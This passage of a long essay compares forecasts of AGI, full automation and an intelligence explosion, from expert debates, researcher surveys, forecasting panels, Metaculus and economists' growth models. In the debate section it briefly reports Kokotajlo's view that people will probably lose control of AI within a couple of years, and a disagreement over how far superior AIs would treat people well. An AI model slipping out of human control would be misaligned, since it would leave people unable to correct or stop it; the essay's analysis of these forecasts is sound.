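| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

Erdil's rows forecast different events, so they don't show a single forecast moving from 2060 to 2040. Growth above 5% depends on how widely people use AI, whereas the remote-work forecasts concern what AI can do. The summary that Patel published with the November episode doesn't specify whether "full automation" includes physical work. If the term does include it, Erdil has brought his date forward by more than the five years between his last two rows, because he now expects a harder event sooner.

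The rows about remote work are the easiest to compare. Their dates moved about eighteen years closer in a year and a half, with most of that change coming within a few months of 2025, which suggests that Erdil was not firmly committed to these numbers. The interview's headings are also imprecise. The part in which Erdil gives 2045, twenty years ahead, is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

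Erdil explained part of the change in the conversation with Barnett. AI had reached top-level competition mathematics in about half the time he had expected, and the AI companies' revenue had also grown faster than he expected. Barnett asked why, if progress kept surprising him in the same direction, Erdil didn't move all the way to Barnett's dates. Erdil replied that he would have moved much closer based on revenue alone, but he saw no comparable progress in AI's everyday competence. That was a fair answer in early 2025, but it is harder to give now that he expects AI to cope with any unfamiliar game within about a year.

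Barnett's dates are less extreme than they look beside Erdil's. Growth of 5% would be remarkable for a rich country but hardly a break in history. Growth of 30% would be a much better sign of a singularity. Barnett leaned towards about twenty years for that, and he gave even human-level AI only a 70–80% chance of producing it.

### The debate with Kokotajlo

In November 2026, Patel's guests agreed more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. In Erdil's description, it continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and ten years of progress might take six months.

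Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too thin for a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, and METR's report on Anthropic somewhat supports him. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, although the data behind the guess are private. But Erdil doubts that the loop would keep going on a fixed stock of chips, and an acceleration now doesn't show that it would.

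Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge and that either number is alarming enough for society to need a workable plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a good outcome from superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty. They disagreed about how well AIs that far outnumber and out-think people would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

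Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation depends partly on an intelligence explosion, which he considers unlikely. If he gives a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029, and an explosion would bring full automation well before 2040, then it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points behind that median. If no explosion has happened by 2029, his implied chance of full automation by 2040 falls to 30 out of the remaining 80, or about 38%. (If he gives it a 10% chance instead, the figure falls to 44%.) His forecasts therefore imply a median later than 2040, and quite possibly after the fifteen-year window, for the slower route through the whole economy that he, Besiroglu and Barnett spent years describing.

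## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say

Kokotajlo, Erdil and their colleagues are a small group who have spent years forecasting AI. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people, but most of them have thought about the question far less.

AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that payment increased participation. 2,778 people took part, 15% of those whose addresses worked.

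Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and another 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. They published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within ten years, 50% within thirty and 90% within eighty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The one for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 but doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

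| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date barely changed over six years of progress up to 2022, but in the next survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was 13 years earlier. AI Impacts also widened its invitation for that survey from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample, so opinion probably did change. The FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which suggests that researchers have only a vague idea of when it will happen.

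The 2023 survey's forecasts are now three years old, though it was still the latest in the series when the paper came out. Its respondents also know much more about AI than about forecasting. Only 7.6% of them had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but many of the answers were quick guesses.

### Every task, but not every job

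A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore roles such as jury service in which being human matters in itself. Reluctant employers and human-only roles therefore can't explain the gap unless respondents ignored those instructions.

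Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain it either. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, both groups were large, and the gap appeared in all three surveys. (Because nobody answered both questions, no individual respondent was inconsistent.)

Physical work is a more plausible explanation and could well account for part of the gap. Although the definition of HLMI covers physical tasks, the phrase "machine intelligence" may make people think of office work, whereas the FAOL group had just been thinking about truck drivers and surgeons.

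But the same pattern appears for a job with hardly any physical work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers about HLMI and found that respondents asked for a probability gave a median 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, which is also by 2033. So this group gave a higher chance that machines would be able to do everything than the other group gave that they would be able to do AI research.

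Only the HLMI group had to assume that no major disruption would hold back science, which might have affected the answers. In the raw answers, the median chance within twenty years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Since 2% is one-fifteenth of 30%, the assumption could explain the whole difference only if respondents thought a major disruption was at least 93% likely within twenty years, and hardly anyone believes that.

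The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL group gave a date for full automation, they gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it, whereas the HLMI group wasn't asked to think of the hardest task. Full automation can't come before the last job is automated, so the FAOL group had more or less committed themselves to a late date by the time they were asked about it.

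Naming a job may also make people more cautious, because it reminds them of the parts that are hard to automate, like the work that Erdil's travel agent does besides booking flights. That would explain the low figure for AI researchers.

If these two explanations are right, the FAOL group answered the question literally and the HLMI group gave a date for something easier, perhaps machines that are better than people at most things. The 2047 date would then be closer to a forecast of AGI than of full automation. The survey can't confirm this, because AI Impacts always asked about particular jobs before asking about FAOL. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap.

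Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and weights the answers equally, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. If the two groups had different events in mind, though, the 2073 date doesn't forecast either one. Adamczewski's complaint about how people use the survey is more convincing. Of seven later publications that quoted either result, none gave only the FAOL figures, while six gave only the HLMI figures and so left out the survey's other date, which is in the next century.

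### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also split each group in half. One half named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL).

Respondents who named years put an even chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years after the survey, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057, 34 years after. The fifteen-year window closes between those dates, so whether respondents thought HLMI would more likely than not arrive within it depended on how the question was asked.

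This effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Neither form is obviously right, and Grace and colleagues accept that such a large effect is evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged answers.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In Adamczewski's combined figures, a quarter gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

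As a third method, AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, rather than asking for a forecast. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or 2042. That is close to the end of the window, but HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, and half of them would take longer.

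### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

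The panel's first three surveys found little sign that economists are more sceptical than people who work at AI companies. Of 408 comparisons between the expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

The panel forecast AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

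- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same post instead describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which would be much harder. The figures below rest on the assumption that panellists used the longer definition. That definition leaves out all physical work and up to a tenth of the tasks in every desk job, so it is considerably easier to meet than HLMI.

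Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave 80%. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it would. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The post's own heading gives 2050 as the median without mentioning the assumption. To include the possibility that AGI doesn't come this century, multiply each figure by 80%:

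- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

This is an approximation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. In a panel of three, for example, the first person might give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 10% chance that it comes by 2039 if it comes before 2100. The second might give 100% and 25%, and the third 60% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the three people's overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 8%, 25% and 36%, so the true median is 25%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

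The superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047, which implies a chance of a little over 40% by 2050. In a 2022 tournament, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a median of 20.5% for AGI by 2050 and only 1% by 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was to judge whether AGI existed for that tournament, so the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable. Still, superforecasters used to be much more sceptical about AGI than experts were, and those on this panel are not.

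The institute misreported the answers to a different type of question when it launched the panel. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

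But 23% was a predicted share of the vote. A respondent who is 51% sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report and launch post. The AGI question also relies on the panel's later opinion, but respondents give the probability that a majority will agree, so it doesn't have this problem.

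In the spring of 2026 the panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Level 10 is probably the closest thing to a singularity in any of these surveys. On average, experts gave it an 11% chance and superforecasters 8.5%. For level 9, the averages were 24% and 23%.

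Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These are the panel's most recent forecasts of AGI and of AI's overall importance, and both predate AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In 2025 the median expert gave AI only a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

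### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts anyone can submit, gives much earlier dates than the panel. In the second half of 2026, its median date for the first "general AI" was November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The criteria, as *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them on another forecasting site, require a single unified system that can:

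- pass a two-hour Turing test by text, images and audio, with judges who do their best to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-and-answer test of academic and professional knowledge
- solve at least 90% of a standard set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

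Unlike the panel's AGI, this system needs robotic skill. But it could pass all four tests and still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy, and it could cost any amount to run. These looser requirements probably explain much of the twenty-year difference between the two medians. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may find this one more interesting.

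Metaculus also has a "weakly general" version, with a median forecast of September 2027. It replaces the model car and the expert knowledge with easier tests, including school-level mathematics and an old Atari game. The system's training data must include fewer than ten of the school exams. Today's models are far better at mathematics than the test requires, but their training data almost certainly includes more than ten of the exams, so a strict referee might not count them.

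A smaller group of 357 forecasters gave a median estimate of 28 months for the delay between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This date is only approximate, because medians don't add exactly and different people answered the two questions. But the site's forecasters seem to expect superintelligence at about the same time as a robot that can build the model car.

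Thirty-five forecasters gave a median estimate of 7.4% a year for world economic growth five years after AGI. That would be more than double the usual rate, but far below the 20–30% that Growiec and Prettner associate with their singularity.

Metaculus' forecast date for the first general AI has moved a lot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that it had fallen from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. A stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a date of April 2030 in early 2025. By late October 2025, the median had risen to June 2033. The latest figure, November 2030, is seven months later than the one from early 2025, despite AI's progress in between.

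Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, produced an average date of 2041, which looks like perfect support for the fifteen-year assumption. But the forecast dates from January 2023, before most of the progress that has changed other people's minds. (At least one website has republished it with a date of January 2026.)

Samotsvety (2023) defines AGI by a demanding Turing test. The AI competes against people from the top 5% for general knowledge, who may consult experts, while judges try to identify the AI. It passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the people. Because judges might still identify an AI long after it had become hugely capable and valuable, the group told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

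Eight people gave forecasts, with an average chance of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The date of 2041 is the average of their eight medians:

2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050, 2060

Six of the eight people in the group had medians in the 2030s, and the other two had later medians that raised the average to 2041. The midpoint of the list is 2038, and nobody's own median was 2041.

The group had also quickly raised its estimate. Its previous forecast gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, while the January figures imply about 50%. Samotsvety attributes the change partly to further thought and partly to using the latest AI systems. It warns that its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, and that members who find AI important may have been more willing to take part. It also thanks Eli Lifland for contributing, so its forecast isn't fully independent of the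 AI Futures Project's.

### What the public expects

Ordinary people mostly expect slower progress. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of a random sample of Swedish adults, conducted between June and October 2024, with 1,026 replies (a 25% response rate). Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and those who did tended to think it would take more than twenty years.

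More of them, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, so some Swedes must expect machines that people can't control but that still can't do every job. Those expectations can be consistent, since a machine could be more intelligent than any person and still be unable to cut hair. Respondents in both this survey and the survey of AI researchers were more sceptical on the question about jobs than on the one about intelligence.

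The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts, superforecasters and members of the American public on its panel in what year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

### The chances by late 2041

Hardly any of these surveys included a question about 2041, so most of the figures in this table are linear interpolations between the nearest published points.

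| Source | Date of survey | Event | Chance by late 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI | About 40% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | FAOL | About 13% |
| Adamczewski, combining the two | October 2023 | Full automation of tasks or jobs | Under 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | About 24% |
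| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI matters as much as the rise of humans | 11% (by 2040) |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including the model car | Over 75% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes the demanding Turing test | About 50% |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | June–October 2024 | Machines can do all types of jobs | Fewer than 28% of Swedes expect it |

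The superforecasters' figure for AGI would be slightly above the experts' 24%, since their conditional median is three years earlier.

Most of these numbers would probably be higher if the same people answered today. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. The surveys in the table are also too old to reflect reactions to METR's report on Anthropic.

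Most of the events in the table also fall short of a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense. When AI Impacts asked what would follow HLMI, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Applying those figures to the HLMI forecast gives only about a 10% chance that such machines will exist by late 2041. The expert panel gave almost the same chance, 11%, for a change as great as the rise of humans, although it consisted of different people, who answered a different question two and a half years later.

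## The view that change will be gradual and no singularity will come

People who expect gradual change usually expect AI to keep improving, but they doubt there will be a sudden break. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who argued against a singularity in 2016, predicted superhuman machines but doubts that self-improvement would run away. "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and argues that people and institutions take up new technology slowly. Economists who take this side think AI could raise growth for decades, but that the tasks it can't do will hold back the benefit from those it can.

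### Walsh's arguments ten years later

Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, but without runaway growth. The ten years of progress since then provide some evidence on his six arguments.

In one argument, Walsh borrows Vinge's fast-thinking dog to argue that faster chips alone won't make a machine intelligent. That is true, but AI companies used the extra computing power to train larger networks on more data, and these could do things smaller ones couldn't at any speed. Walsh had already attributed then-recent gains in speech recognition largely to larger networks and data sets.

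He also argued that human intelligence is one point on a spectrum that starts with cockroaches, so nothing special should happen when machines pass it. AI has since passed the best people at Go and at some kinds of mathematics without an intelligence explosion at that point. But Kokotajlo's argument only requires the human level to matter for AI research, which people currently do. Once AI can do all of that research, human speed will no longer limit it.

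Walsh particularly stressed the difference between doing a task well and getting better at learning. In 2016 he could write that deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. This argument has held up worst. AlphaEvolve now helps its developers train the model it runs on, and Anthropic reported that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*. A narrower version of the argument still holds, because writing code is only part of research. An August 2026 essay concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists it among their most important essays.

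The argument from diminishing returns, which Chalmers also took seriously, has held up best. Walsh supports it with what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a subject like cognition, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Companies have more than offset these diminishing returns by raising their spending, but they can't do that indefinitely unless AI itself supplies the extra research effort.

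Walsh's last two arguments concern limits on intelligence and computation. Physical laws limit any machine, and intelligence itself may have limits, much as people seem unable to maintain more than 100 to 250 stable relationships. Some problems are impossible for any computer, and others get harder so fast that even exponentially improving machines would fall behind. But people face the same mathematical limits, and Walsh concedes that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the maximum. If the limits are far above the human level, an intelligence explosion would transform the world before reaching them.

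He also objected that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, is logarithmic in effective compute. Two people can therefore look at the same progress and disagree about whether it is steady or explosive, although the effects of AI on the world are easier to agree about.

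### Invention, products and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton concentrate on those effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay separates invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products built with them) and diffusion (people adopting the products and reorganising their work). In an example from the law review site Jotwell, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion.

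Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but users have to learn what it gets wrong, and organisations may need to change their rules. Some of those changes require many parties to act together. In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Safety also slows adoption. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* repeats the original essay's point that many systems in practical use still rely on decades-old statistical tools.

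Competition can also offset the benefits of AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more documents, neither gains much, and the case doesn't get cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor see such arms races in legal services and scientific research.

They expect the transformation to take decades and call this their median outcome, but they don't attach probabilities. In the world they describe, people remain in control and spend more and more of their work supervising AI. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They don't claim that progress ends there, and they write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

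Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood the essay. The two expect AI to affect society slowly even if the technology improves quickly, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. This position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI can test it.

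### Their replies to critics

Scott Alexander was surprised that the essay barely discussed AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so a better technical design can't remove them. They admit in a footnote to their reply that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does become able to improve itself.

By July 2026 this qualification had become part of the main argument. In a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improvement. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But his concession means that someone who expects runaway AI research in 2027 can now accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about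 earlier technologies and still expect a discontinuity.

Alexander also attacked two of Narayanan and Kapoor's firmest predictions. They had written that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution never selected anyone for accurate forecasting, so there is probably plenty of room to improve on human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools as well as biology, and that AI is one of those tools.

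That reply makes the prediction too easy to defend. A team that may consult the best AI available can always match it by copying its answers, even if the people contribute nothing. The original wording, with its "simple automated tools", is a fairer test.

In the more recent *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the only disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. Theahura suggests that a company could automate a stubborn task by paying people to record themselves doing it and training the next model on the recordings. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still expect a long delay, since employers don't automatically adopt a machine that can do a job. Theahura has a better case about the long run, because slow adoption only delays the loss of jobs to machines.

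### How much people use AI

In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reported that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would rise by just 0.5% to 3.5%, so a technology can be popular and still have almost no effect on the economy.

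Evidence from businesses early in 2026 also pointed to gradual change. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* cites a large National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees told Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as in the previous quarter. Even Sam Altman called the pace of adoption "sort of surprisingly slow", given what AI could already do.

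Medicine is the best example of how AI use can spread without replacing anyone. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

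One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggests that some barriers to adoption are easier to remove than they look. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to that mode automatically. OpenAI had removed the barrier by changing the model menu, without millions of people having to learn anything.

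These figures are good evidence that AI hadn't transformed most work by early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because the AI people were using couldn't do whole jobs, and slow uptake of an assistant doesn't show how fast firms would adopt AI that could replace workers. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the tenfold growth in Anthropic's revenue. Some users were adopting AI very quickly, though they may have been mainly programmers.

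### The delay between AGI and wide use

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates the "diffusion gap", the delay between AGI's arrival and the point when AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

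Alexander bases the ten-year estimate on the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC on nearly every measure, so he halves the figure.

He argues for a shorter gap because AI could manage its own adoption. A firm that bought computers in the 1980s also had to find specialist software and people who understood it. AGI could do the work of the IT department, connect itself to the firm's systems and train the staff. The firm could sign a contract one day and have the AI start installing itself the next.

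Regulation is Alexander's main reason to expect a longer gap, because an AI that can draft a licence application still can't grant the licence. He expects AI to start in jobs that need no approval, build a track record there and use it to win approval elsewhere. He notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

Alexander's threshold is half of knowledge work, and much knowledge work is done in ordinary offices that no regulator supervises. AI could therefore take over half of it while hospitals and air traffic control were still resisting. Alexander would then be right about the threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples would still hold.

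Adding ten years to his median for AGI gives 2044, a little after the fifteen-year window ends. If the two delays are independent, interpolating between his figures gives roughly a 30% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work by late 2041. But in the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s.

He also expects AI to take about four years to go from AGI to beating the top human geniuses in most fields, less than half the time he allows for adoption. If his median estimates are right, superhuman AI would exist while many offices were still learning to use less capable AI. Someone judging by everyday life could then miss the kind of singularity Vinge described until well after it had begun.

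### Weak links

Economists have a reason to expect slow growth even if firms adopt AI at once. If an economy needs every one of its tasks, the worst-performed tasks limit the whole economy. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made its O-rings, simple rubber seals, too brittle to work, and the rest of a very expensive machine couldn't make up for them. The economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of production on this idea, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains.

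Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that we each have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive.

A small example shows how the limit works. Suppose an economy spends half its money on task A and half on task B, and its output, Y, depends on how much of each gets done:

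1/Y = ½ × 1/A + ½ × 1/B

At the start, A, B and Y all equal 1. If AI does ten times as much of A, output rises to 1.82, and if it does a hundred times as much, output rises to 1.98. If A becomes unlimited, 1/A falls to zero, which leaves 1/Y = ½, so output doubles. The first tenfold increase in A delivers most of the gain, and all further increases add less than a fifth of the original output.

The general formula comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*:

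output multiple = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task to make up for less of another. It is one half in the example, but Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the remaining tasks a tighter constraint.

| Tasks that become free | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
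|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All mental work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Almost all tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of σ, unlimited free mental work would make the economy only about a fifth bigger. If σ reached 1, making even one task free would make output infinite, so the conclusion depends heavily on σ, which economists estimate from past data. The default setting in Epoch AI's GATE model is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's, which helps explain why the model produces explosive growth.

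As in GATE, the gain is larger if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. In the example, where labour is the only input, output would quadruple. Retraining on that scale would take years, but some of it would surely happen within fifteen.

### When the last weak link goes

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, with AI also helping to produce the ideas behind further automation. In their model, if machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the present trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

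The best-known economic argument for gradual change still leads to a singularity, though the weak links delay it until machines can do every task. If even 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. Their examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

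The historical half of the paper gives reason to take automation seriously. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). But they had to ask ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Their results imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation actually went at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

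Their fast scenario isn't an upper limit either. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. The two camps could agree on every equation here and still disagree about 2041, because the equations don't determine how soon AI will learn the remaining tasks. On the other hand, the fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is already behind it.

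### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion by considering the demand for computing. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The essay mostly reprints *Singularity draft review* (2005), his review of Kurzweil's book, which he posted as John Q.

Quiggin had waited six weeks for that book to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship to bring one. Computing had raced ahead while much of ordinary life stood still. (A commenter replied that the delay was legal, since nobody had arranged a local publisher or a download. If so, the story fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than Quiggin's.)

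Quiggin imagined computing becoming a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then fall to zero. Or they might take over more and more of the economy, which would then grow at the speed of the computer industry. He saw a precedent in telecommunications, where progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990, once the technology became digital. He wrote that a few years of such progress across the whole economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

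Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy only 50% more, they spend 25% less. Steady growth of around 3% a year requires the fall in price and the rise in quantity to balance almost exactly, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He suggests they might balance for a reason seen in weather forecasting, where each equal improvement in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power.

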